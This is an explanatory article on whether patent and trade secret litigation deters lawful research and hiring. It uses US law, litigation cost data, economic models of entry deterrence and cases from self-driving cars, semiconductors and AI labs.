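# Do patent and trade secret lawsuits chill research? The evidence, with self-driving cars as a case

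## What can the owner of a patent or trade secret stop others from doing?

Patents and trade secrets are two of the main legal ways companies keep others from using their technology. A patent is a published, time-limited right to exclude others from an invention, even those who invented it independently. A trade secret is valuable information that outsiders do not generally know and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Owners of either can sue, and in technology industries they often sue a direct rival or an engineer who has just joined one. People usually defend both rights by arguing that companies would spend less on research if anyone could take the results. A common worry is that the lawsuits also frighten people who have taken nothing, which lawyers call a chilling effect. How strong that effect can be depends first on what an owner can get from a court. In the United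 States, where Waymo sued Uber over self-driving technology in 2017, this differs a good deal between the two rights.

| | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | New, useful and non-obvious inventions | Almost any valuable business or technical information |
| How the owner gets it | Application and government examination | Reasonable secrecy measures, no application |
| Publication | Compulsory | Ends the protection |
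| Duration | Until 20 years after filing | As long as the secret holds |
| Independent invention a defence? | No | Yes |
| Reverse engineering a defence? | No | Yes |
| Criminal penalties for violation | No | Yes |

### Patents: a right against everyone

*35 U.S.C. § 154. Contents and term of patent; provisional rights* lets a patent owner exclude others from making, using, selling or importing the invention. The invention must be new, useful and non-obvious, according to the US government guide *What is a Patent*. The inventor must also describe it in enough detail for others to carry it out. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Trade secrets* presents the patent system as an exchange in which the inventor discloses the invention and receives some years of exclusivity. Competitors may read the patent, learn from it and try to design around it, but they need a licence to practise the invention.

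Whether a competitor infringes a patent does not depend on how it got the idea. Suppose a small team builds a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, entirely from its own calculations. If the design falls within the claims (the numbered sentences that define the invention's boundaries) of a rival's patent, the team infringes even if nobody on it had heard of the patent. The team can infringe before its lidar reaches the market, because US law has no broad exemption for research.

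### Trade secrets: a right against improper conduct

The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines trade secrets broadly, to include all types of financial, scientific, technical and engineering information. A customer list or a circuit layout can qualify, for example. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

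The owner of a trade secret can stop much less than a patent owner can. Trade secret law forbids misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing a secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. Improper means include theft, bribery, espionage and persuading someone to break a promise of confidentiality. They do not include reverse engineering, which means working backwards from a finished product to learn how it works, and the statute also expressly protects independent derivation. As USPTO explains, two companies can legitimately hold the same secret if each found it independently. Weber and Lee (2025) write in *Trade Secrets 2025* that patent infringement is a strict liability offence and misappropriation is not. The lidar team above would therefore have a complete defence to a trade secret claim, but its only defence to the patent claim would be to show that the patent was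 invalid.

The definition extends liability beyond the person who took the secret. A company that uses a secret is liable if it knew, or "had reason to know", that the information came through someone who owed another company a duty of confidence. So when an engineer brings a former employer's designs to a new job, the new employer can be sued even if none of its managers asked for them.

### Injunctions, damages and prison

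An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as using a technology. For a company with one product, this can be worse than paying damages. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 eBay ruling, a patent owner who wins at trial must still show, among other things, that money would not repair the harm before a court will grant an injunction. *10.7 Civil remedies*, a chapter on US patent litigation from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), reports that courts still generally grant injunctions between direct competitors, but sometimes let the infringer pay a royalty and keep selling while it removes the disputed feature.

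In trade secret cases, a court can issue an injunction before any misappropriation has occurred, because the federal statute (reproduced in full by WIPO) covers threatened as well as actual misappropriation. The injunction cannot prevent a person from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. However, state law also applies, and some state courts will bar a job move under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, reasoning that the employee could not help using the old employer's secrets.

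A patent owner can recover the profits it lost to the infringer, or at least a reasonable royalty, which courts usually set by estimating the licence the two sides would have agreed on when the infringement began. The owner of a misappropriated trade secret can recover its losses plus any further gains the defendant made, or else a royalty. Wilful conduct can increase damages under both laws. A judge can raise patent damages to as much as three times the amount found, though the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Halo v. Pulse* generally reserved this for egregious cases. For wilful and malicious misappropriation of a trade secret, the federal statute allows an additional award of up to twice the damages, so the total can also reach three times the original amount.

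These extra sums can make up most of a verdict. When a jury awarded Zest Labs $223 million against Walmart in 2025, $150 million of it was punitive, according to CRA's *Trade Secret Lit Watch August 2025* (2025), a bulletin from a consulting firm. Courts often reduce or overturn large awards later. Jackson, Prewitt and colleagues' *2025 Trade Secrets End of Year Report* describes two examples. In *Insulet v. EOFlow*, a dispute over medical devices, the judge cut a $452 million award to $59.4 million in view of the injunction, and an appeals court overturned a $2 billion verdict in Virginia. However, a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $194 million against Tata Consultancy Services, more than half of it punitive.

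Stealing a trade secret is a crime, unlike infringing a patent. It can bring up to 10 years in prison, or up to 15 years and a $5 million fine if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. An organisation can be fined three times the secret's value to it. Prosecutors have to prove intent, so an engineer who merely remembers how a former employer did things is not a typical defendant. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is a more typical one. ALTO Litigation's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* reports that a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on 14 counts for copying 1,255 internal documents about Google's AI and supercomputing technology while working for, or founding, companies in China.

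### The Defend Trade Secrets Act and the growth in lawsuits

Until 2016, only government prosecutors could enforce the federal law on trade secrets, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, and a company that wanted to sue a rival over a stolen secret relied mainly on state law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave owners their own federal claim. The secret has to relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, a requirement a technology company can easily meet. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it. In extraordinary circumstances, the Act also lets a judge order the seizure of property that holds the secret before the defendant has had a chance to respond. If the seizure is wrongful, the defendant can sue for damages.

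Plaintiffs took up the new claim quickly. Levine and Sichelman (2018), in *Why Do Startups Use Trade Secrets*, cite a count of 473 cases under the Act in its first twelve months. Federal trade secret filings reached a record of more than 1,500 in 2025, with claims under the Act in over 80% of cases, according to LexisNexis' *Tracking Trends in Trade Secret Litigation*, which uses data from the company's court-data service, Lex Machina. CRA's *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 1,552, up 20% from 2024. Federal suits in California rose more steeply, from 120 to 208, according to the Daily Journal's *Boom times for trade secret cases and antitrust settlements* (2026), which also drew on Lex Machina's data.

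These numbers cover every industry and every kind of trade secret. They include suits against employees who took a hard drive and suits against employees who took nothing, so they don't measure how common theft or intimidation is. Some of the long-run growth may also come from disputes that would once have gone to state courts.

### How a lawsuit proceeds, and what it costs

A suit begins with a complaint, which describes what the defendant allegedly did. The plaintiff may then ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts until the trial. Such requests are common in trade secret cases, where the owner can argue that disclosure permanently destroys a secret. The next stage, discovery, is usually the most intrusive. Each side must hand over documents, emails and sometimes source code, and its employees must answer questions under oath.

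Patent and trade secret cases differ most in how the parties learn what is in dispute. A patent is a public document, and the judge rules on the meaning of its claims before trial. A trade secret has no such document, and plaintiffs' lawyers often work out the list of secrets only when they file the suit, or later. Courts disagree about how long plaintiffs may wait. Jackson and colleagues report that one federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a complaint in 2025 because the plaintiff had not identified its secrets well enough, while another refused to require that precision so early in the case. Under the second court's approach, a defendant may spend months without knowing exactly what it is accused of stealing.

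Most cases never reach a verdict. About 65% of the federal trade secret cases that closed between 2023 and 2025 probably settled, according to Lex Machina figures cited by ALTO Litigation. The cases that went to trial took a median of 1,124 days to get there, a little over three years.

The standard source on cost is the American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Report of the Economic Survey* (2025). The association asked lawyers to estimate the total cost of a case over one patent or one other asset, including outside lawyers, expert witnesses, travel and similar expenses. The median estimates for 2024 are below.

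| Amount at risk | Patent, through discovery | Patent, through trial and any appeal | Trade secret, through discovery | Trade secret, through trial and any appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | $250,000 | $450,000 | $112,500 | $275,000 |
| $1 million to under $10 million | $450,000 | $750,000 | $300,000 | $925,000 |
| $10 million to under $25 million | $750,000 | $2 million | $400,000 | $1 million |
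| $25 million or more | $2 million | $3.5 million | $2.5 million | $3 million |

Small disputes are expensive for their size. A patent case over less than $1 million costs $450,000 to litigate to the end, which is at least 45% of the amount at stake. In the largest cases, the parties spend more than half of the total by the end of discovery, before trial. Ending a dispute through mediation or arbitration costs less, but the median was still $500,000 for trade secret disputes in the top bracket.

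These figures are more reliable as orders of magnitude than as exact amounts. Only 34 lawyers supplied the patent estimates and 12 the trade secret ones, and AIPLA advises caution with any question that drew 30 or fewer answers. The median estimate for the largest trade secret cases was $2.65 million in 2014, $7.5 million in 2018 and $3 million in 2024. Those changes probably have more to do with which lawyers answered the survey than with what lawyers charged.

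In American courts, each side ordinarily pays its own legal fees. A court can make the loser pay the winner's fees in an exceptional patent case, or where someone brought a trade secret claim in bad faith. Most of the lawyers in the survey thought that defending a trade secret case costs about as much as bringing one. A company that proves it did nothing wrong can therefore still be left with millions of dollars in legal fees.

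### Why AI and robotics companies lean on secrecy

Much of what an AI or robotics company knows is easier to hide than to patent. Its training data, tuning methods and test records stay on its own computers, and customers see only how the finished system behaves. Levine and Sichelman give Google's search algorithm as an older example. Secrecy also suits technology that changes quickly. A company that improves a secret process can keep protecting it as a secret, but Linton notes in *Importance of Trade Secrets* that changes to a patented process may require a new application.

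Companies also turn to trade secrets because patents have become harder to enforce. Cornerstone Research's *Intellectual Property Litigation US Trends in Global Perspective* attributes the shift to administrative review of patents and limits on injunctions, among other obstacles. Lawyers who spoke to Law360 for *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* pointed to weak legal protection for AI technology in general and fierce competition for engineers. Law firms and litigation consultants have an interest in promoting this trend, but the filing counts are consistent with it. Levine and Sichelman add that startups may choose secrecy partly to keep their employees from working at competitors, a motive directly relevant to research.

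Hardware is harder to keep secret, because a rival can buy a sensor and take it apart. A robotics company may therefore patent its lidar and keep the software behind it secret, and a departing engineer may know a lot about both. The line between lawful reverse engineering and misappropriation is less clear for AI models. In *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, a Massachusetts federal court has had to consider whether it is lawful to prompt a model until it exposes its confidential workings.

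### Deterring theft and chilling research

A chilling effect on research occurs when people or companies abandon or avoid lawful research, hiring or market entry because they fear a lawsuit. Deterring unlawful acts doesn't count. If an engineer leaving for a competitor decides not to copy a folder of laser designs after remembering what happened to Linwei Ding, the law has deterred a theft, as Congress intended. But it is a chilling effect if a startup with its own lidar design turns down a good applicant from a larger rival, even though she would bring no files and use no secrets, because the startup could not survive three years of litigation to prove it.

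Patents complicate the distinction because an independent inventor can infringe one in good faith. If a company drops a project that would have infringed a valid patent, it has given up something it had no right to do without a licence. Society may still lose, but the loss comes from the patent right itself and not from fear of a mistaken or unaffordable lawsuit. That fear chills research when a company drops a project that no valid patent covers because finding out would cost $3.5 million.

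## Why would a lawsuit deter rivals who have copied nothing?

A company that has copied nothing still has to pay lawyers if it is sued, and it could lose because judges and juries sometimes make mistakes. If the expected cost of being sued is larger than what a project is likely to earn, a sensible company will drop even a lawful project.

### A model of the decision

Let V be a project's net value, meaning the profit the company expects after every cost except litigation. A company that cares only about the average outcome goes ahead if

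V > q(C + pL)

Here q is the chance that somebody sues, C is the cost of defence, p is the chance that the defendant loses, and L is the cost of losing in damages, redesign and lost sales. The defendant pays C whatever the verdict and L only if it loses, so a suit costs it C + pL on average. Multiplying by q accounts for the chance that nobody sues.

In a hypothetical example, a startup has designed its own lidar, and the project is lawful and worth $2 million before any legal costs. The startup estimates a 30% chance of being sued. A suit would cost $4 million to defend and carry a 25% chance of losing another $20 million, for an average cost of $9 million. With a 30% chance of a suit, the expected cost is $2.7 million. That is more than the project is worth, so the startup drops it, even though the chance of being sued and losing is only 7.5%.

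| Change to the example | Expected cost of litigation |
|---|---|
| None | $2.7 million |
| The startup is certain to win (p = 0) | $1.2 million |
| Half the chance of a suit (q = 0.15) | $1.35 million |
| Half the cost of defence (C = $2 million) | $2.1 million |
| Twice the loss (L = $40 million) | $4.2 million |

If courts were perfectly accurate, the startup would go ahead with the $2 million project. But $1.2 million of the expected cost would remain, so it would still drop a lawful project worth $1 million.

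If the lidar does infringe a valid patent, p is the risk of a correct verdict, which isn't part of the chilling effect. But the startup often can't tell in advance whether its lidar infringes.

Real disputes usually end sooner than in our model. Lanjouw and Schankerman (2003), in *Enforcement of Patent Rights in the United States*, studied 13,625 patent suits filed between 1978 and 1999 and found that about 95% settled, often before the pretrial hearing. Many disputes never reach court. Ziedonis (2003), in *Patent Litigation in the U.S. Semiconductor Industry*, cites a survey in which British managers estimated that they settled 87% of infringement disputes without a lawsuit. Settling saves legal fees, but our startup would be better off paying up to $9 million to settle than fighting to the end, and a plaintiff can use that in negotiations.

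The model also leaves out attitudes to risk. A large company can accept a 7.5% chance of losing $24 million, but that loss would bankrupt a startup with $10 million in the bank. Bankruptcy limits what the startup's shareholders can lose, so some founders may gamble on a project that fails the formula's test. Others have most of their wealth in the company and will turn down projects that pass it.

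### What makes a suit likelier or more expensive

A company can't easily check in advance whether it will infringe a patent. According to *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope*, applicants try to claim as much as they can, and examiners have considerable discretion over what to allow. The boundary may stay unclear until a court compares the patent with a rival's product. There are also a great many patents to read. *Patent Privateering* (Kim, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) points out that if boundaries were clear, a company could find the patents it needed and license them before investing. In practice, it may discover a patent only after it has spent the money. Vague boundaries raise q, because more patent owners have a plausible claim, and they raise p for an innocent company, because a court is more likely to err.

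Defending a lawsuit takes staff time as well as legal fees. The $4 million in the example is twice AIPLA's median for a patent case with that much at stake, to allow for costs beyond legal fees. Engineers have to spend time on discovery and managers on decisions about the case, and Kim and colleagues put the median time to trial at more than two and a half years. Trade secret suits may take up even more staff time, since *Beyond the Headline Trends* (Rivera and Masarek, 2026) describes them as less likely to be resolved early than other types of case.

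It is hard to predict how much a defendant could lose. Cornerstone Research reports that the median award of patent damages is generally in the low single-digit millions, while the average sometimes rises into the tens of millions because of a few huge verdicts. Several verdicts between 2019 and 2025 exceeded $300 million. A company estimating L needs the average, so large verdicts against other companies can raise its expected cost even if most defendants pay far less.

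The loss also grows once a company has built something. Hold-up means extracting more than an invention is worth by threatening to stop a product that already uses it. Suppose a manufacturer could have avoided a patent by spending $1 million on a different design before building its factory, but changing the finished production line would cost $30 million. Before construction, the patent owner could charge no more than about $1 million for a licence. Afterwards, it can ask for nearly $30 million for the same invention.

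*The patent paradox revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) describes how exposed semiconductor manufacturers were to hold-up by patent owners. A state-of-the-art chip factory cost about $100 million in the early 1980s and was expected to last 10 years. By the mid-1990s it cost over $1 billion and was useful for little more than five. One chip could contain hundreds or thousands of patentable technologies, with many owners. Managers told Hall and Ziedonis that Polaroid's patent suit against Kodak had changed their view of the danger. Polaroid won almost $1 billion, and the court barred Kodak from the instant-camera business. Until then, managers had generally expected an infringer to pay royalties and carry on. The 2006 eBay ruling has probably weakened the threat of such a ban, though less so between direct competitors.

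Investors can make the problem worse because they usually can't tell whether an accusation is true and may prefer to wait for the court's answer. By then, a startup may have run out of cash. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which patent suits made it harder for small firms to raise capital.

### Why a company might sue at a loss

So far, q has been a fixed number, but the plaintiff chooses whether to sue. A suit that costs more than it can win may still be worth filing if it deters other rivals.

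It isn't obvious that fighting one rival would deter others, as the game theorist Reinhard Selten showed. In his model, an incumbent faces 20 potential entrants, one after another, and would rather give way to any one of them than fight. When the last entrant arrives, there is nobody left to deter, so the incumbent gives way. The 19th entrant can work this out. It knows the incumbent can't deter the 20th by fighting the 19th, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier entrant, so threats to fight should deter nobody.

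Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a little uncertainty reverses this result. In their model, an entrant gets 0 if it stays out, b (a number between 0 and 1) if it enters and the incumbent gives way, and b − 1, which is a loss, if it enters and the incumbent fights. Entrants also think there is some small chance that this incumbent likes fighting. When n entrants remain, including the one now deciding, that entrant stays out if the chance is greater than b to the power n.

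Because b is less than 1, this threshold is tiny when many entrants remain. If b is one half and entrants think there is a 10% chance that the incumbent likes fighting, the first 17 of the 20 stay out. At 1%, the first 14 still stay out. An ordinary incumbent would fight any of them that did enter, even at a loss, because giving way once would reveal that it doesn't like fighting, and everyone after that would enter.

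Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached much the same conclusion from slightly different assumptions. The incumbent only has to make entry less profitable than the entrant's other options, not drive anyone out of business. A reputation for fighting is worth more when the incumbent expects more future challenges, which suggests that a dominant company in a growing field has the most to gain from one. They also found that as entrants' doubts about the incumbent become very small, fights become very rare, but the threat still deters entry. If the same is true of lawsuits, a field could have few suits because the threat of them is deterring rivals.

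Both papers are about market entry and price wars, which differ from lawsuits in important ways. A company can start a price war whenever it likes, but a judge can dismiss a weak suit early and sometimes make the plaintiff pay the defendant's fees. A patent owner also risks a ruling that its patent is invalid, which would free every other rival to use the invention. In Kreps and Wilson's model, later entrants see how every earlier fight went, whereas companies often settle lawsuits in secret. The theory shows that suing at a loss can be rational, but not that companies commonly do it. Economists have since looked for the deterrent effect among engineers who leave litigious employers.

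### Counterclaims and defensive portfolios

A company that sues a rival may face a counterclaim, in which the defendant sues the plaintiff in the same case, often for infringing the defendant's patents. Suppose the plaintiff in our example expects to win $5 million on average (a 25% chance of $20 million) and to spend $4 million on lawyers, so suing is worth $1 million. If the defendant can respond with an equally strong patent claim, the plaintiff also expects to lose $5 million, and the suit is worth minus $4 million before the cost of fighting the counterclaim.

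Many technology companies therefore keep a defensive portfolio, a set of patents held mainly so that they can sue back. Two companies with large portfolios have good reason to leave each other alone, or to sign a cross-licence that lets each use the other's patents. This lowers q for both companies, but a newcomer with no patents gets no such protection.

Semiconductor companies built up these portfolios even though research managers in the industry, surveyed in 1983 and 1994, rated patents among the least effective ways to profit from their inventions. They relied more on secrecy and on being first to market. Yet Hall and Ziedonis found that the industry's patents per million dollars of research spending doubled between 1982 and 1992, from about 0.3 to 0.6. The rise followed the creation in 1982 of a specialised appeals court that strengthened patent owners' rights.

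To find out why, Hall and Ziedonis interviewed managers at seven chip companies and analysed the patents of 95 chip companies between 1979 and 1995. One manufacturer had increased its patent applications from about 100 in 1993 to over 650 in 1996, with a fairly stable research budget, by patenting inventions that it would previously have left unpatented. The statistical analysis also found that the increase came mainly from companies with expensive factories, which had the most to lose from an injunction. Hall and Ziedonis call the result a "patent portfolio race". Some licensing negotiators even bargained on the number of patents each side held, which rewarded companies for patenting trivial inventions.

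Hall and Ziedonis quote an executive who estimated that a new manufacturer would have to spend $100 million to $200 million on licences for basic manufacturing principles, without receiving any useful technology in return. This is one person's estimate, but it fits the theory, since an established company could cover much of that cost by licensing its own patents in exchange. However, the sample leaves out IBM, Motorola and the large Asian manufacturers, which held many of the patents that the other companies were worried about.

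The strongest evidence that patent portfolios prevent lawsuits concerns suits that the portfolio's owner might bring. Lanjouw and Schankerman estimated that a small, unlisted American company with 100 patents had a 2% chance of litigating any given patent, against 0.5% for a similar company with 500. They think companies with more patents to trade can settle disputes without going to court. But the company with 500 patents would still have slightly more suits in total, about 2.5 compared with 2. The estimate also doesn't directly measure q, which is how often others sue the company.

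Patent lawsuits continued in the chip industry despite the portfolio race. Ziedonis followed 136 American semiconductor companies from 1973 to 2001 and found that about 56% were involved in at least one patent case. The number of cases per dollar of research spending was up to 93% higher in 1986–2000 than in the previous decade. Companies that only designed chips had more than twice the litigation rate of manufacturers and mostly sued each other. Portfolios may have discouraged manufacturers from suing, since their factories were at risk, but the comparison can't show how many suits there would have been without the portfolios.

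A company without suitable patents can buy some. When Hyundai and Texas Instruments failed to renew a cross-licence, Hyundai sued in 1991 over five patents, four of which it had bought from outside inventors. A newcomer with enough money can do the same. It even has one advantage, because a counterclaim threatens the plaintiff's sales, and a dominant company has far more sales to lose than a startup.

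Counterclaims are a less reliable defense against a trade secret suit. The defendant can still assert its patents, but it can't stockpile trade secret claims, because it has one only if the plaintiff has misappropriated its secrets. Defendants may look for other grounds to countersue. When Joby Aviation sued Archer Aviation, another electric air taxi developer, over trade secrets, Archer countersued, alleging that Joby had misrepresented the source of some aircraft materials and concealed ties to China. *Court Allows Joby Trade Secret Claims To Proceed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge let part of Joby's case proceed and dismissed Archer's counterclaims, but gave Archer permission to amend them.

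### Patent owners that sell nothing

A non-practising entity is a patent owner that sells no product. It can't infringe anyone's patent by making or selling something, so even a defendant with the largest defensive portfolio has nothing to countersue over. Such entities filed 55.4% of the patent suits in US district courts in 2025, and 90.3% of those in high technology, according to the *Patent Dispute Report* from Unified Patents, whose business is challenging their patents. Cornerstone Research, using a narrower definition, puts the share at 46% for 2024, up from 18% in 2005.

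Since the eBay ruling, these owners have found it particularly hard to get an injunction, so their suits put a company's money at risk more than its product. Some people defend them because they help small inventors enforce patents against large companies that would otherwise ignore them.

A company that fears a counterclaim can also sell its patents to a non-practising entity, which then sues the company's rivals. Kim and colleagues call this privateering, after the private ships that governments once licensed to attack their enemies. In data on American companies from 2003 to 2021, they found that companies whose rivals were technologically strong and inclined to retaliate sold somewhat more patents to non-practising entities. Sales were 4.14% higher at the 75th percentile of their measure of this threat than at the 25th. The buyers were more likely to use those patents against the seller's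 competitors than against other companies.

After such sales, competitors filed fewer patents in the same areas of technology. That could be a chilling effect, or competitors may have done the same research and kept it secret. They also became less likely to cite the sold patents, apparently to avoid being sued, so part of the change was in how companies described their inventions. Most of the sellers with this motive were large, well-funded companies, which doesn't fit the claim that non-practising entities champion small inventors.

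### Keeping away from crowded fields

If litigation costs deter research, companies with especially high litigation costs should avoid areas where rivals hold many patents. *Patenting in the Shadow of Competitors* (Lerner, 1995) tested this on new biotechnology firms. Those with high litigation costs were less likely to patent in subclasses (narrow technical categories) where others already had many patents, particularly if the others had low litigation costs. The pattern held when Lerner tested several alternative explanations.

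The model predicts this, because a rival that can sue cheaply is more likely to sue, and C is larger for the firm with high litigation costs. Later authors have sometimes described the result more strongly. Bessen and Meurer (2005), in *Patent Litigation Explosion*, write that the threat of litigation deters biotech firms from innovating in some fields. But Lerner observed where firms patented, not what they researched. A firm might research a crowded field and keep the results secret, or move to a less crowded one and invent just as much there. Moving could benefit society if it reduced duplicated work, or harm it if new research was most valuable in the crowded fields.

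### Pledges, networks and patent review

A patent pledge, which is a public promise not to enforce certain patents, lowers q for anyone who relies on it. In 2014, Tesla pledged not to start patent suits against anyone who used its technology in good faith. Pledges usually have conditions, and Tesla's excludes companies that have asserted intellectual property rights against it. A pledge also covers only the patents of the company that makes it, so other patent owners, who may be the more likely plaintiffs, can still sue a newcomer.

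The LOT Network (short for "licence on transfer") is meant to protect its members from lawsuits by non-practising entities. Members agree that if one of them sells a patent to such an entity, every other member automatically receives a licence to it. This makes privateering against fellow members pointless. But members can still sue each other directly, and the agreement doesn't help with patents that no member has ever owned. Pledges and the LOT Network don't normally cover trade secrets.

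Patent office review mainly lowers p. Under inter partes review, which Congress created in 2011, a company can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel a patent because earlier patents or publications show that the invention was not new or was obvious. The challenger has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, an easier standard to meet than the one courts apply. Review can also lower q, because an owner with a weak patent may not sue if that is likely to provoke a challenge.

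This route became much harder to use in 2025. The board has to agree to hear a challenge, and Unified Patents counted a record 607 refusals on procedural grounds that year. The board accepted 64.6% of challenges to patents held by non-practising entities in the first quarter, but only 33.6% in the fourth. For patents held by operating companies, the share fell from 81.6% to 53.2%. Many challengers turned to an older procedure, ex parte reexamination, in which they file a request and then have little further role. Requests rose from 437 to 726.

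John Squires, the director of the patent office, took personal control of these decisions in late 2025. *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges* (Quinn, 2026) reports that he returned decisions about a challenge's merits to the board's judges from 16 November 2026. The office also proposed stricter rules in October 2025, which were still not final a year later, according to *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (McDermott, 2026). With narrow exceptions, these rules would stop anyone from challenging a patent claim that the office or a court had previously upheld, no matter who had brought the earlier challenge. A startup could therefore lose this option because another company had argued an earlier challenge badly years before.

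Supporters of the rules worry instead about the small company that owns the patent. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), a paper from a group that campaigns for stronger patents, cites official figures showing that 54% of petitions are among several filed against the same patent. The owner has to pay for its defence each time, and defeating one challenger doesn't prevent another from filing.

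### Protection also raises the return on research

The model treats V as fixed, but the right to sue can raise it. Suppose a new sensor costs $10 million to develop and would bring in $8 million in sales if rivals could copy it, or $14 million if they couldn't. Without protection, the project would lose $2 million, so nobody would start it. With protection, it would be worth $4 million, enough to cover the $2.7 million expected cost of litigation in the earlier example. A law that deters one company from a $2 million project can therefore also make another company's project worth starting.

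Protection may matter most to small companies, which can't rely on large factories or established customers to stay ahead of imitators. C4IP argues that people are more willing to invest in a startup with patents because investors can sell or license them if it fails. C4IP takes a side in the debate, but Hall and Ziedonis found some support for this view. While manufacturers were building up patent portfolios to bargain with, more companies that specialised in chip design entered the industry, and their managers said that patents helped them raise venture capital. When Hall and Ziedonis asked what would happen without a patent system, both manufacturers and designers worried that new design firms would be discouraged from entering.

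Much of what a losing defendant pays goes to another inventor, so in principle damages discourage some research and reward other research. Legal fees and engineers' time are losses to both sides. Making litigation cheaper would therefore seem to reduce the chill without weakening the reward, but companies might also sue more often.

Theory alone can't show whether first inventors gain more than everyone after them loses, and in fast-moving industries most companies are in both positions at once. The balance probably differs between industries. In the surveys that Ziedonis cites, research managers in only a handful of industries, including pharmaceuticals, chemicals and medical devices, considered patents an effective way to profit from inventions. The chip industry, where each product builds on hundreds of other people's inventions, was not one of them.

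## How does hiring from a rival become a legal risk?

Many trade secret suits begin when an engineer changes jobs. Hiring taint is the legal risk a company takes on when it hires someone who knows a rival's secrets, whether or not it uses any of them. In the earlier model, such a hire raises q, the chance of a suit, because the rival now has someone to suspect. It also raises p, the chance of losing, because a court may struggle to tell what the recruit remembered from what she worked out independently.

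### From the interview to the first project

Suppose our lidar startup wants to hire an engineer who designs lasers for a larger rival in California. Approaching her is lawful. In *Cypress v. Maxim* (2015), the chipmaker Cypress sued Maxim, a competitor that had recruited its touchscreen engineers, and claimed that their identities were a trade secret. The names were available from an industry website and published patents, according to IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name*. Cypress had to pay Maxim's legal fees.

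The interview is riskier because the engineer has to show what she can do, and much of her past work is confidential. The startup can safely ask what kinds of problems she has worked on. If it asks for the rival's laser settings or tells her to bring a prototype, it is encouraging her to break a promise of confidentiality. Many employers ask for something in between, a technical presentation about a past project.

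An engineer who resigns after several years may still have work files on her phone, in a personal cloud account and on a home computer, even if she never meant to take anything. If she keeps them, she will have her old employer's documents while working for a competitor, but quietly deleting them may appear to be destroying evidence. It is usually safer to tell the old employer and agree on how to return them.

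If the engineer's first project at the startup is a laser that resembles the rival's, the rival can cite the resemblance and her knowledge of the original as evidence of copying. The startup can answer that it developed the design independently, but it has to show how, which is harder with her on the team. When the product is an AI model, the plaintiff may have more trouble than the defendant. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, points out how hard it is to show that a particular stolen file shaped anything inside a model.

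The rival may also be more suspicious if several of her colleagues leave with her. A group departure doesn't prove misappropriation, since people often leave together because they are unhappy with their employer or enjoy working with each other. But a manager who recruits colleagues while still working for the old employer may breach a duty of loyalty, even if nobody takes a secret.

### General skill and specific secrets

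An employee may take general skill and experience to a new job, but not the old employer's specific secrets. Our engineer can use her understanding of optics and her knack for finding faults in a circuit. She can't use the rival's unpublished alignment tolerances, even if she never copied a file and has them only in memory.

Many cases are less clear. Suppose she spent two years discovering that a promising lens coating cracks in cold weather. Knowledge of what doesn't work can be a trade secret too, because it would save a competitor the same two years. Yet she could hardly forget it, or say nothing while her new colleagues order the coating.

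California courts generally want evidence of what the employee did, not just of what she knows. In *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020), a state appeals court held that possessing information does not prove that someone acquired it improperly. In an earlier federal case, *FormFactor v. Micro-Probe* (2012), the plaintiff couldn't identify any misappropriation by a former vice president, so it hired a clinical psychologist, who concluded that the man's brain "cannot do anything but use" what he had learned. According to IPWatchdog, the judge excluded this testimony as irrelevant.

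### Inevitable disclosure

The psychologist offered a version of inevitable disclosure, the doctrine some state courts use to bar job moves. The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a senior PepsiCo manager in California, accepted a job at Quaker, which sold the competing drinks Gatorade and Snapple. He knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans for the coming year. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but not a non-compete, which would have barred him from working for a competitor.

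A federal judge in Illinois nevertheless kept Redmond out of the new job for about five months, and an appeals court upheld the order. PepsiCo did not have to show that he had taken documents. The court reasoned that he could hardly make decisions about Quaker's drinks without relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. It also considered the finding that he had not been candid with PepsiCo about his move, so the case doesn't show that knowledge alone is always enough to justify such an order.

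A California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage* (2002), after a sales executive moved from one lock manufacturer to another. State law makes most non-compete agreements void, and the court reasoned that the doctrine would give the employer a similar restriction after the fact, without the employee's agreement. An employer in California can still get an injunction against using a specific secret.

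The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act is closer to California's position, since it doesn't let a judge stop a person from taking a job. An order under the Act also can't conflict with a state law against restraints on lawful work, so a plaintiff can't avoid California's rule by suing under the Act.

This limit has two gaps. A judge who finds evidence of a threat can let our engineer join the startup but bar her from working on lasers, which for a laser specialist may be nearly as bad as a ban. And because state law still applies, a company in a state where courts accept inevitable disclosure can add a state claim to its federal one and seek an order like the one against Redmond. Economists have used these differences between states to test whether the doctrine keeps engineers in their jobs.

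### xAI v. OpenAI

In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's employees and encouraging them to bring source code and other secrets. In its answer, OpenAI (2025) denied improperly encouraging anyone to leave.

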